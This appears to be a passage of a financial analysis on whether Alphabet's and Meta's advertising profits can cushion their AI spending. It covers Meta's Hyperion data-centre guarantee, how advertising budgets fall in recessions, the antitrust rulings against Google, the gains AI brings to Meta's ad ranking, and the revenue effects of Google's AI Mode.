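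Meta has a less visible kind of commitment to Hyperion, its largest data centre project, in Louisiana. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta rents the site on leases that initially last only four years, but it also guaranteed the site's value for the first 16 years of operation, because lenders would not finance a huge data centre on the strength of a four-year lease alone. If Meta leaves and the site is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the venture the difference, up to a limit.

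Suppose the guaranteed value is $20 billion when Meta leaves. If another AI company would pay $22 billion for the site, Meta owes nothing. If the market has collapsed and the best offer is $5 billion, Meta could owe $15 billion for a data centre it no longer uses. The venture raised about $27 billion of debt, which gives an idea of the sums at risk. Hyperion has since grown, as Deutscher (2026) reported in July in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*, and a similar guarantee on the expansion would raise Meta's exposure.

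The premise that the companies can stop spending if the bet fails is therefore only partly true. Alphabet and Meta can stop signing new contracts immediately, and both signed so many in the third quarter of 2026 that this alone would make a large difference. But they would probably need several years to bring down spending on existing contracts, a delay Reality Labs never faced.

### Reusing, renting and selling the servers

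But Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that Meta's core business could profitably use much more computing power than it had, and that in the worst case Meta would build more slowly for a while and grow into what it had built. Meta has grown into spare capacity before. Zuckerberg said in a 2024 interview that the company once ordered about twice as many AI chips as it needed to recommend videos in Reels, and that the spare chips later helped to train its language models.

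Moving chips back from language models to ads should also be possible, but the quantities are much larger, since Meta plans to invest about five times as much in 2026 as it did in 2023. Meta would give the first spare servers to the most useful jobs in ad ranking, so each further batch would add less. Leaving servers idle is expensive too, because two years is more than a third of the five and a half years over which Meta depreciates them. Buildings last longer, but BTW Media warns that a site leased years in advance may not suit the power and cooling needs of later chips.

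Alphabet can rent out spare servers more easily than Meta because Google Cloud already has customers, sales staff and software, while Meta would be starting late. Zuckerberg hinted at a cloud business in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported plans to sell other companies access to Meta's models. Selling access would recover little if customers preferred rival models, but renting out the servers alone could still bring in money.

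Alphabet can also sell its TPU chips as complete systems. It began recording revenue from a limited number of these agreements in the second quarter of 2026 and expected to record most of the revenue in 2027. These sales move only some of the risk to the buyers, because some agreements include options that Alphabet accounts for as rights of return. Falling prices would also reduce profit faster for chips held for sale than for Google's own servers, because Alphabet has to value unsold chips at no more than it expects to get for them, however profitable Search is.

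All these remedies work best if only one company fails. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1992 that specialised equipment sells badly in an industry slump, because the companies that could make the best use of it are short of money at the same time. This applies well to AI servers, because the obvious buyers for Meta's would be Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and the AI laboratories, and most of them have been buying servers for the same reason as Meta.

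Rental prices already change a lot without a slump. In June 2025 Amazon's cloud division cut the price of some servers with Nvidia chips by up to 45%. In January 2026, when chips were scarce, it raised the price of some reserved capacity by about 15%. If AI failed across the industry, prices would probably fall by much more.

In the example of the $100 billion of servers, a company might sell them after three years for $40 billion if its rivals were still expanding. It would lose $60 billion, no more than the research company that stopped on the same day. If every company were selling and the best offer was $10 billion, it would lose $90 billion. It might also have to pay out on guarantees like Alphabet's backstops or Meta's promise at Hyperion, which cost more as the value of data centres falls.

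## How advertising budgets behave in a downturn

The cushion argument also depends on the advertising surplus surviving a recession. Economists have found that advertising spending usually falls by more than the economy does. Google's advertising revenue has fallen from a year earlier in only three quarters since the company went public in 2004, and never by more than 8%. But for most of that time advertisers were moving their budgets online, so the record probably makes Google and Meta look safer than they are now.

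### Why companies cut advertising

When its sales fall, a company can stop an advertising campaign within days, whereas closing an office or dismissing staff takes longer and costs money. *The Role of National Culture in Advertising's Sensitivity to Business Cycles* (Deleersnyder, Dekimpe and colleagues, 2007) gives further reasons why advertising falls in a downturn. Managers often earn more for meeting short-term sales targets, so they move money from advertising to discounts and other promotions, which work faster. Some advertisers go bankrupt. Others cut their budgets because their rivals have, since managers are harder to blame for doing what everyone else does.

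A company that keeps advertising in a downturn may lead its rivals to keep spending too. In *Brand Advertising Competition Across Economic Cycles*, Özturan, Deleersnyder and Özsomer followed 105 consumer goods brands over ten years and found that managers reacted more aggressively to rivals' advertising in downturns.

When one advertiser cuts back by bidding less in Google's auction, the price another advertiser pays can fall. In a recession, Google can therefore lose revenue even from advertisers that want as many clicks as before.

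Even a company that stayed calm would spend less. Hall (2012), in *The Cyclical Response of Advertising Refutes Counter-Cyclical Profit Margins*, starts from a standard result about the most profitable advertising budget:

advertising ÷ sales = *α* ÷ *ε*

Here *α* is the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises 1%, and *ε* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%. If *α* is 0.12 and *ε* is 6, a company should spend 2% of its sales on advertising. If its sales then drop by a tenth and neither number changes, its advertising budget should drop by a tenth too.

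Some economists think profit margins widen in recessions because costs fall while companies keep their prices unchanged. Each extra sale would then be worth more, so companies should advertise much more. With *ε* at 6, a 1% rise in price relative to cost should raise advertising's share of sales by about 5%. Hall found in US data that the share fell in recessions.

### How much advertising falls

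Hall compared advertising with unemployment from 1950 to 2010. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, advertising fell by just under 1% relative to the output of the private economy. By this estimate, a recession that raised unemployment by five points and cut output by 3% would reduce advertising by about 8%. Two other ways of separating recessions from long-term changes gave an effect less than half as large, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

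Deleersnyder and colleagues studied 37 countries over periods of up to 25 years, ending in 2004. They measured how each country's advertising spending and gross domestic product (GDP) moved together around their smooth trends. On average, when GDP was 1% below its trend, advertising was 1.4% below its own. In the United States, the figure was 1.9%.

Advertising spending moved in the same direction as the economy in 104 of the 118 combinations of country and medium studied. Spending on magazine and newspaper advertising swung more than spending on television advertising, and radio spending swung about as much as the economy. The study left out online advertising.

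Advertising spending can fall below its trend and still grow. If GDP falls 3% below its trend and advertising falls 4.2% below its own, a medium that normally grows 10% a year would still grow by about 6%, while one that normally grows 2% would shrink by about 2%. A recession is therefore more likely to reduce revenue at a mature, slow-growing business than at a young, fast-growing one, even if both are equally sensitive to the economy.

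More recent research suggests that advertising has become more sensitive to economic growth. In *Aggregate Advertising Expenditure in the U.S. Economy*, Silk and Berndt (2020) combined four sources of US spending data covering different parts of 1960 to 2018. They estimated that advertising grew by about 1.4% for each 1% of GDP growth, with neither adjusted for inflation, until the late 1990s, when the figure rose to about 1.9%. Internet advertising began to take off at roughly the same time.

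The timing doesn't prove that the internet was responsible. The US had only two recessions between 1996 and 2018, and Silk and Berndt lacked the data on digital ad prices needed to explain the change. Deleersnyder and colleagues had also found a figure of 1.9 for the US, using a different method and only offline media. American advertising may have been this sensitive to the economy even without the internet.

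Jung Kim's *National Culture and Advertising Sensitivity to Business Cycles* (2020) tested online advertising more directly, with data from 59 countries over 35 years. Kim found that advertising was much more sensitive to the economy than earlier studies had shown, and that its sensitivity had grown since online advertising appeared. Kim also reports "initial evidence" that online spending reacts more strongly than traditional spending. This evidence calls for caution, because online advertising grew very fast for most of its history, and it is hard to tell a cyclical boom from the growth of a new medium.

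### Google and Meta in past downturns

The table shows advertising revenue in billions of dollars, from the companies' quarterly results, with the change from a year earlier in brackets.

| Quarter | Google, 2008 | Google, 2009 | Google, 2020 | Google, 2022 | Meta, 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 5.1 (+40%) | 5.3 (+5%) | 33.8 (+10%) | 54.7 (+22%) | 17.4 (+17%) |
| Second | 5.2 (+35%) | 5.3 (+3%) | 29.9 (−8%) | 56.3 (+12%) | 18.3 (+10%) |
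| Third | 5.4 (+28%) | 5.8 (+8%) | 37.1 (+10%) | 54.5 (+3%) | 21.2 (+22%) |
| Fourth | 5.5 (+16%) | 6.5 (+17%) | 46.2 (+22%) | 59.0 (−4%) | 27.2 (+31%) |

The financial crisis temporarily slowed Google's year-on-year revenue growth, which fell from 40% to 3% in five quarters. Revenue in the first quarter of 2009 was 3% lower than in the previous quarter, but by the end of the year, year-on-year growth had recovered to 17%.

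In 2009, however, Google was still taking business from newspapers and television. Silk and Berndt put digital media at only 15% of the US advertising market in 2010. In a hypothetical market of $100 million, that share would be $15 million. If a recession cut every budget by 10% and advertisers also moved $5 million from newspapers to the internet, online spending would rise 23% to $18.5 million, although the market as a whole would shrink. If advertisers had already been spending $60 million online, the same recession and the same shift would have cut online spending by 2%.

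The second case is closer to the present. Digital media take about 60% of advertising spending worldwide outside China, twice their share in 2017, according to The Economist's *AI is not the only threat menacing big tech*. Even while it was winning customers from newspapers, US internet advertising fell by about 3% in 2009, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, though Google did better than the industry as a whole.

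The recession of 2020 is weak evidence for other reasons. It officially lasted only two months in the US. The lockdowns that caused it also pushed sellers to advertise online, because shops were closed and people were at home in front of screens. Governments also sent money to households and small businesses. An ordinary recession would bring fewer of these benefits, or none.

Google's advertising revenue fell 8% in the second quarter of 2020, and its search revenue fell 10%, partly because travel companies had little to sell. Meta's advertising revenue was flat in the first three weeks of April but grew over the quarter as a whole.

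The slowdown of 2022 may be the most useful of the three, even though the US had no official recession that year. Google's advertising revenue grew 33% year on year in the last quarter of 2021 and fell 4% in the same quarter of 2022, when Meta's revenue was falling too. The strong dollar and the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping explain some of this. But the economy kept growing, and Silk and Berndt's estimate would predict far less than a 37-percentage-point drop in the growth rate. Their estimate is for the whole advertising market, and a single company's revenue can move much further.

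### Whether digital advertising is sturdier now

People in advertising have claimed before that a new medium had escaped the business cycle. In 2000 Sumner Redstone, who ran the owner of the music channel MTV, declared advertising "no longer cyclical", according to The Economist. The next year US advertising spending fell by 9.4%, which Deleersnyder and colleagues describe as the biggest drop since 1938.

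Supporters of digital advertising have better reasons than Redstone did. An advertiser often pays only when someone clicks, and can see which clicks led to a sale. If the shoe shop pays $1.20 a click and one click in 20 leads to a sale, each sale costs it $24 in advertising. If it makes $40 on a pair of shoes before advertising, stopping the ads would reduce its profit. A manager who can show this to the finance department has a good defence against a general budget cut.

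But the same calculation can also lead the shop to spend less. If customers become cautious and only one click in 30 leads to a sale, each sale costs $36 in advertising and the ads are still just worthwhile. At one in 40, the cost rises to $48, and the shop has to bid less than $1 a click or stop advertising. Measuring results this way protects Google and Meta from panicked cuts, but it also means that a fall in consumer spending directly lowers their ad prices.

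Having many advertisers also helps. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in protest at its handling of hate speech, but Meta's advertising revenue still grew 22% that quarter. Its 100 largest advertisers had supplied only 16% of its revenue in the previous quarter, so it could do without some of the best-known ones. But this diversification works only when customers leave for unrelated reasons, and a recession affects millions of advertisers at once.

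Many of those advertisers are small firms, which have less cash to see them through a bad year. The Economist suggests they may be the quickest to cut. They can pause a campaign on Google or Instagram in minutes, whereas a company that has booked television slots months ahead may have to pay for them. In an older study, Deleersnyder and colleagues thought flexible contracts might help explain why print advertising swung more than television.

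The kind of advertising that suffers in a downturn seems to depend on which advertisers are in trouble. In the last quarter of 2022, Google's search revenue fell 2% and YouTube's advertising revenue fell 8%, as one would expect if advertisers protect the ads whose results they can measure best. But in the spring of 2020, search revenue fell 10% while YouTube's advertising revenue rose 6%. Past downturns therefore don't show that charging advertisers by result makes an ad business safe.

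On balance, the evidence suggests that digital advertising has become more exposed to recessions. The Economist reports a 2025 Goldman Sachs estimate that the link between US economic growth and digital advertising had strengthened since 2020. Digital advertising also already has most of the market, so it can't keep growing by taking budgets from offline media, however managers behave.

### The advertising market at the end of 2026

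Advertising is booming for now. The table combines WPP Media's December forecast with WARC's October forecast. WPP Media buys advertising for its clients, and its forecast comes from Business Quarter's *Global advertising growth forecast rises to 11%* (2026). WARC is a research company, and its forecast is reported in *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

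| Forecast growth in worldwide spending | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|
| WPP Media: all advertising | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| WARC: all advertising | 11.9% | 8.4% |
| WARC: social media | 21.3% | 14.6% |
| WARC: search | 14.2% | 8.8% |

Part of the expected slowdown is routine, because the Winter Olympics, the football World Cup and the US midterm elections all fell in 2026 and 2027 has no comparable events. The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026) also mentions a maturing market.

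Forecasts of advertising growth are imprecise. In December 2025 WPP Media expected growth of 7.1% in 2026, according to its *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026). It raised that to 8.9% in June and to 11% in December. An error of four points in a good year suggests that forecasters could miss a bad year by as much. WPP Media and WARC both attribute part of the boom to AI investment, so a failure of AI could also reduce the advertising profits needed to pay for it.

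Advertisers are showing a few signs of caution. In a survey of 67 global marketers, who together spend more than $42 billion a year, 37% planned bigger budgets for 2027, down from 46% the year before and 49% the year before that. More About Advertising's *Media budgets feel the heat for third year in a row* reports that 22% planned cuts. The survey covers large companies, so it is weak evidence about the small firms on which Google and Meta depend. Google's search growth also slowed during 2026.

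Some of the money may also move to other companies' AI services. WPP Media expects ads in AI-generated search to bring in $9.8 billion in 2026 and $22.9 billion in 2027, and The Media Leader reports that much of this comes from traditional search budgets. Google sells some of these ads itself, so it won't lose the whole amount.

WARC has also estimated that a worsening crisis in the Gulf would, in a severe scenario, put $39.6 billion of advertising spending at risk in 2026 and $54.1 billion in 2027 (MediaPost, *WARC Revises Global Ad Outlook Upward, With $94B Caveat*, 2026). Subtracting the 2027 figure from WARC's October forecast would still leave growth of about 4% that year.

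The result is similar for a recession of ordinary size. If GDP fell 4% below its trend, the estimates of 1.4 and 1.9 imply that advertising would fall 5.6% to 7.6% below its own trend. WARC forecasts growth of 8.4% for 2027, so the market would grow by about 1% to 3%. This calculation is rough, and it treats 8.4% as the trend when some of that growth may be a temporary boom. If underlying growth were 5%, advertising would shrink by up to 3%.

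Neither result is a collapse, and the stability premise still holds in that Google and Meta would very probably keep making large advertising profits. But as Meta found in 2022, profit can fall sharply when revenue is flat and costs are rising.

### Court rulings against Google

Google could also lose advertising revenue in a strong economy, because US courts have found that it broke competition law in two separate cases.

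The smaller risk comes from advertising technology. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the software that websites use to manage their ad space and the exchanges that auction it. The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell AdX, its exchange, while Google offered to make its products work better with rivals' products. Brinkema heard closing arguments on the remedy in November 2025.

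Even if Google sold AdX, it would keep most of its advertising business. Ads on other companies' sites and apps brought in $29.8 billion in 2025, a tenth of Google's advertising revenue, and AdX accounts for only part of that. If Google passes 70% of this revenue on to the sites and apps, losing all of it would cost Google at most about $9 billion a year, or 6% of Google Services' 2025 operating profit.

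The search case concerns a much larger business. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop the payments. In September 2025 Mehta refused both requests. Google may still pay to be the default, but it can't demand exclusivity, and it must share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Mehta later limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

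These remedies are likely to work slowly, if they work at all. A competitor has to turn the data into a search engine that people prefer, or offer Apple more than Google does when the contract comes up each year. If a competitor made Apple a higher offer, Google could lose revenue quickly, or keep it by paying Apple more, which would reduce the surplus even if advertising didn't fall.

A ban on payments, which the Justice Department originally sought, might hurt Google less than it seems. Evidence in the case showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, and that Apple received 36% of the revenue from searches in its Safari browser. That implies Safari searches brought in about $56 billion, a quarter of Google's advertising sales that year. If a ban had driven half of those searches to competitors, Google would have lost $28 billion of revenue but saved the $20 billion. If fewer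 than 36% of the searches had moved, Google would have come out ahead, and Apple would have borne most of the cost.

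## Whether advertising and AI could fail together

The cushion argument also assumes that a failed bet would leave the advertising surplus intact, which is a safe assumption for a drug laboratory or a headset but less safe for AI. A bad year for AI could also be a bad year for advertising, because Meta uses AI to choose its ads, Google is showing AI answers where it used to show links and ads, and AI companies buy both computing power and advertising. Some kinds of AI failure, however, would help Google Search.

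### When bad outcomes coincide

Suppose Harbour's advertising produces $40 million in a strong year and $20 million in a weak one. Its AI project pays for itself if it succeeds and costs $30 million a year if it fails. Advertising has a 20% chance of being weak, and the project has a 20% chance of failing. The table shows how much cash Harbour has left.

| | AI succeeds | AI fails |
|---|---:|---:|
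| Advertising strong | $40 million | $10 million |
| Advertising weak | $20 million | −$10 million |

Harbour runs short only if its AI spending fails and advertising is weak. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance of both happening is 20% of 20%, or 4%. If advertising is weak in half of the cases where AI fails, the chance rises to 10%. Harbour has $30 million left on average either way, so an analyst who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

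The chance can also be lower than 4%. If people stopped searching the web because AI had succeeded, advertising would tend to be weak when the AI project was doing well, and Harbour would rarely need to cover both losses at once.

### What AI adds to Meta's advertising

Meta's advertising revenue rose 26% to $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company showed 10% more ads than a year earlier, at an average price 14% higher, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). AI may have contributed to both increases. Better recommendations keep people in the apps longer, which lets Meta show more ads, and better ad selection makes each ad worth more to the advertiser.

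Meta's software chooses an ad in stages. A system called Andromeda first narrows the stock of ads to plausible candidates, and other models then estimate how likely the person is to click or buy. *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model that Meta uses to train these models, because running it each time someone opens an app would be too slow and expensive. The 2026 version of GEM learns from Facebook, Instagram and Reels together, whereas earlier systems handled them separately.

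Better predictions can raise the price of a click even if advertisers won't pay more per sale. The shoe shop makes $40 on a pair of shoes before advertising, so if one click in 20 leads to a sale, a click is worth $2. If Meta finds better-matched people and one click in 16 leads to a sale, a click is worth $2.50. The shop and its rivals can then bid 25% more per click.

Meta has published many figures for these gains. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or an app install.

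| Period | Gain reported by Meta | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | About 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook | Rijo |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 2% more conversions on Instagram in tests of a new ranking model | PPC Land |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook and over 1% more conversions on Instagram | Rijo |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook | Hutchinson |
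| GEM, period not given | 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click rate across Meta's apps | Li and colleagues |

The 2025 figures appear in Rijo (2026), *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, and in the trade site PPC Land's report on Meta's results. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Hutchinson (2026), *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*. Rijo points out that Meta has not published what it compared GEM with, or whether the gains came from live experiments or tests on old data.

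*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one Meta experiment in much more detail. It tested a language model that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. Meta trained the model on pairs of old ads that differed only in their text, teaching it to prefer wordings like those that had drawn more clicks. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave about 35,000 US advertisers, chosen at random, either this model or an earlier one that only imitated good ads. Advertisers with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per ad shown. If the models had been equally good, a difference at least that large would have appeared by chance about 3% of the time.

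The experiment is good evidence that AI can improve ads, but it measured clicks, not sales. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show what AI adds over a human writer working alone. Some of the extra clicks may otherwise have gone to other advertisers, in which case Meta's overall gain was less than 6.7%.

Individual improvements to the ranking models seem to be much smaller. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (2026) describes a new way of tuning Meta's models, which the company used in 34 model updates. In tests with live users, the updates together raised Meta's main business measures by 0.36%. If that meant 0.36% more advertising revenue, it would be worth about $0.9 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, enough to pay many engineers.

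Advertisers can't easily check Meta's figures themselves. If a shop compares two ads, Meta's software may show them to different kinds of people, so the ad that sells more may have reached people who were already more likely to buy. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) examines this problem.

### How much of Meta's growth came from AI

The published gains can't be added directly to revenue. Meta reported that one quarter's improvements raised conversions on Facebook by 15.7%, but the average price of its ads rose only 14% in a whole year. Advertisers probably kept part of the benefit as profit, and some of the purchases would have happened without the ad.

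Comparing Meta with the wider market gives a rough estimate of how much AI adds to its advertising revenue. WARC expects worldwide advertising to grow 11.9% in 2026. At that rate, Meta's third-quarter advertising revenue would have been about $56 billion, $7 billion less than it was. Some of the gap may come from new ad space that Meta had opened in WhatsApp and Threads. But AI's contribution could also be more than $7 billion, because TikTok uses AI to choose videos and ads too, and without AI Meta might have grown more slowly than the market.

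If 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue reached operating profit, as at Harbour, an extra $7 billion a quarter would add about $22 billion a year to profit. Meta plans to invest about $140 billion in 2026. If a third of that went to ads and recommendations, the extra profit would repay it in about two years. If all of it did, repayment would take more than six years, longer than the five and a half years over which Meta depreciates most of its servers. The spending on ads and recommendations therefore looks like a good investment, but the extra profit is unlikely to justify the whole budget.

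Most of these gains would probably survive if frontier models disappointed. GEM uses methods from language models, but it learns from people's responses to ads and doesn't need to write software or hold a conversation. The text model that increased clicks by 6.7% was a small version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. On an October 2025 earnings call, Zuckerberg said Facebook, Instagram and ad recommendations ran on three very large models that Meta wanted to combine into one (Meta, 2025). This work would continue even if customers rejected Meta's AI assistant.

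General-purpose AI does help Meta develop some of its ad models. EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models* (2026) reports that AI agents cut the computing typically needed to train certain ad models by three-quarters and helped engineers adapt three times as many models. But Meta could use another company's agents if its own were worse.

Meta is more likely to lose future growth than current revenue. If improvements in ranking became harder to find, or TikTok and Google matched them, Meta might grow at 12% a year instead of 26%. Its advertising surplus would still rise, but perhaps not fast enough to pay for the servers it ordered and the leases it signed when it expected faster growth.

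### AI answers and Google Search

Google Search has two main AI features. AI Overviews are short summaries above the usual links, while AI Mode replaces most of the page with a conversation. In 2025 Google told investors that searches with AI Overviews earned about as much as those without. But after the third-quarter results of 2026, executives acknowledged that AI Mode still earned less than traditional search, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*.

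Someone who asks AI Mode to compare running shoes may get a satisfactory answer without clicking on anything. Or they may ask five follow-up questions before deciding to buy, and then click on one ad. In that case Google earns less per question but as much per customer, although it pays to compute six answers instead of one.

Suppose 100 traditional searches earn 6 cents each, or $6. If 20 of them move to AI Mode and earn 3 cents each, revenue falls to $5.40. To get back to $6, Google needs another 20 AI Mode questions, a 20% rise in total use. If a traditional search costs half a cent to answer and an AI Mode question costs 1 cent, the total cost rises from 50 cents to 80 cents, so Google makes about 5% less profit on the same revenue.

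Search revenue grew 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter, down from the 17% growth that Pichai (2026) reported for the second quarter in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Slower growth in clicks explains nearly all of the slowdown. Rijo found that paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the first nine months, which implies growth of 12% or 13% in the first half of the year. The average price of a click rose 4% in both the third quarter and the first nine months. If advertisers had been cutting their budgets, they would probably have bid less, which would have held down the price.

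Meanwhile, Xinhua quoted Pichai as saying that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years because of AI. Since searches sped up while paid clicks slowed down, paid clicks per search must have grown more slowly, or fallen faster, than in the previous quarter. One would expect this if AI answers were replacing ads. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, similarly concluded that AI Mode was growing faster than its earnings, though he thought most of the causes Google gave for the slowdown were temporary.

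AI Mode may not be the only cause of Google's slowdown, because YouTube's advertising revenue growth also slowed, from 13% in the second quarter to 9% in the third (Cobb, 2026, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*). AI Mode doesn't replace YouTube videos, so part of Google's slowdown may have come from something that affected both businesses. A general fall in demand for ads probably doesn't explain it, because Meta grew 26% in the same quarter.

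The fall in Alphabet's share price is weaker evidence about Search than it seems. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) reported that the company earned $2.12 a share, when analysts had expected about $3.01. An $8.7 billion loss on its stakes in other companies, which had nothing to do with search ads, would account for about 55 cents of that difference after tax.

Google counters that AI creates places for ads as well as removing them. Many searches show no ads because no advertiser has bid on those words. AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again* describes AI Max, a product that looks for suitable searches an advertiser didn't think of. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said AI Max had made billions of additional searches available to advertisers.

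Meta's experience with Reels is an encouraging precedent for Google. Reels reduced Meta's revenue in 2022, but by late 2023 the company estimated that it no longer did. AI answers may be a harder case, because someone who has received a good answer may have no further use for an ad, while Reels viewers still have to see the ads between videos. Google will have to find out whether people click on ads inside an answer as readily as on ads beside a list of links.

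AI answers can also reduce visits to the outside websites that carry Google's ads, because readers may get what they need from Google instead. Google showed 14% fewer ads on partner sites and apps in the third quarter, but each ad earned 14% more, so revenue fell by only about 2%. Rijo reports that AdSense, which serves websites, shrank while AdMob, which serves apps, grew. Google passes on most of this revenue, so the websites lose more from a decline than Google does.

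### Advertising in ChatGPT and other assistants

People can also take their questions to another company's assistant. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, starting in the US with adults on the free version and the cheapest paid plan. It places labelled ads below an answer and says they don't influence what ChatGPT writes. Microsoft already sold ads in its Copilot assistant, but Anthropic promised to keep its Claude assistant free of ads.

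These products are still small beside Google. WPP Media expects spending on ads in AI-generated search, including Google's own, to grow by $13.1 billion in 2027. That is about 5% of Google's annual search revenue, which is $253 billion at the third-quarter rate, and OpenAI may win part of that growth from Meta or television. The forecast therefore suggests that Search will grow more slowly in 2027 rather than decline.

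An AI assistant can take revenue from Google without selling any ads. If it answers a question about shoes and sends the buyer straight to a shop, the shop has less reason to bid for that person on Google. Subscriptions would be enough to finance such an assistant. Google's own Gemini app, which had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, could have the same effect, but Google would keep the user and could sell ads or subscriptions later.

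Meta faces less direct competition from assistants because few people open Instagram to look something up, though it could lose some of the time people spend scrolling. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose their ads in most countries, so the assistant can contribute to revenue even if nobody pays for it.

### Google Cloud's dependence on AI companies

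Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter, 103% more than a year earlier. Its operating profit rose by $7.5 billion to $11.1 billion, while Alphabet's total operating profit rose by $9.4 billion. A large part of the growth in Alphabet's profit therefore came from customers who were investing in AI.

Alphabet's backlog of $567.7 billion equals more than four and a half years of Cloud revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total doesn't separate AI laboratories from banks, retailers and other customers. A bank can pay for computing from its ordinary profits, but a laboratory that spends more than it earns needs money from investors to keep paying.

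AI laboratories account for some of Google Cloud's largest contracts. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPU chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI also rents computing from Google, and in August 2025 Meta reportedly agreed to spend more than $10 billion on Google Cloud over six years. If Meta cut its AI budget after a failure, part of the saving would come out of Alphabet's revenue.

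If Cloud lost a third of its revenue, or $10.2 billion a quarter, its profit would fall by about $5 billion at the past year's incremental margin of 48%. But Google was adding servers and staff during that year, and it can't get rid of them as quickly. If Cloud lost 80 cents of profit on each dollar of lost revenue, as Harbour does, its profit would fall by $8.2 billion. Cloud would still make a profit of $2.9 billion, and Alphabet's operating profit would be 20% lower.

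Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, about 14% according to court documents reported in March 2025. Because Anthropic is a Google Cloud customer, Alphabet's investment income and Cloud income are linked. Suppose Alphabet invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends $6 billion of it on Google Cloud. Cloud reports $6 billion of revenue, but the cash came from Alphabet. If the laboratory succeeds, Alphabet has a valuable stake and a customer that can pay with its own money. If it fails, Alphabet loses the customer and the value of its stake, and may also have to honour its backstops for data centres that the laboratory had planned to rent.

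The stakes do little to protect the AI budget in the meantime, because Alphabet would need to sell them to raise cash. The price would probably be lowest after AI had disappointed investors.

### AI companies as advertisers

AI companies also buy ads. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertised during the Super Bowl in February 2026, and many smaller companies promote AI apps on Google and Instagram. Their spending with Google and Meta is unknown, but it would have to be enormous to endanger either company. Search, YouTube and Meta's apps together earned $137.6 billion from advertising in the third quarter. At that pace, $5 billion a year from AI companies would be less than 1% of annual ad revenue.

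The dot-com crash of 2001 shows the danger of depending more heavily on such customers. Many of the web portal Yahoo's advertisers were internet start-ups that had raised money from the same enthusiastic investors. When the money ran out, they stopped advertising, and Yahoo's revenue fell 35%, from $1.11 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001. Google and Meta have far more varied advertisers than Yahoo did.

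The indirect effect could be larger. AI investment supports jobs in construction and chipmaking, and rising share prices make some households more willing to spend. Both WPP Media and WARC credit AI investment with part of the current advertising boom. If companies stopped building data centres and share prices fell, shoe shops and airlines might sell less and cut their advertising, as they do in other downturns. This is the main way an AI failure could hurt Meta's advertising, because it could happen even if nothing went wrong with Meta's own software.

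### Different risks for Alphabet and Meta

The outcome depends on how AI fails. The table applies the three kinds of failure discussed earlier to each company's income.

| What goes wrong | Google's advertising | Google Cloud and Alphabet's stakes | Meta's advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals have better models | Could lose searches to rival assistants | Could gain if the rivals rent from Google or Alphabet owns part of them | Little direct effect |
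| Too few customers pay for AI | Less competition from assistants, but a weaker economy | Lose customers and value | Hurt by a weaker economy |
| Competition pushes the price of AI down to cost | Cheaper answers, but more free assistants to compete with | Lower profit on each server | Cheaper ad ranking |

Alphabet has some protection in the first two cases. If ChatGPT or Claude drew people away from Search, their makers would pay some of the money they earned to Google Cloud for computing. But Cloud would have to grow a great deal to offset a serious loss. If Google lost 10% of its search revenue, and 80 cents of profit with each dollar of it, its quarterly profit would fall by $5.1 billion. At its recent incremental margin, Cloud would need about $10.5 billion of extra revenue a quarter to replace that profit, an increase of a third.

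Cheap AI may be the worst case for Alphabet because it could hurt search advertising and Cloud at the same time. Small companies could offer free assistants that answer questions as well as Google does, and customers could pay less to rent Alphabet's servers. Losing 10% of search revenue and half of Cloud's profit would cut Alphabet's quarterly operating profit by $10.6 billion, or 26%, to about $30 billion. Alphabet would still easily pass the profit test, but its cash shortfall would probably grow.

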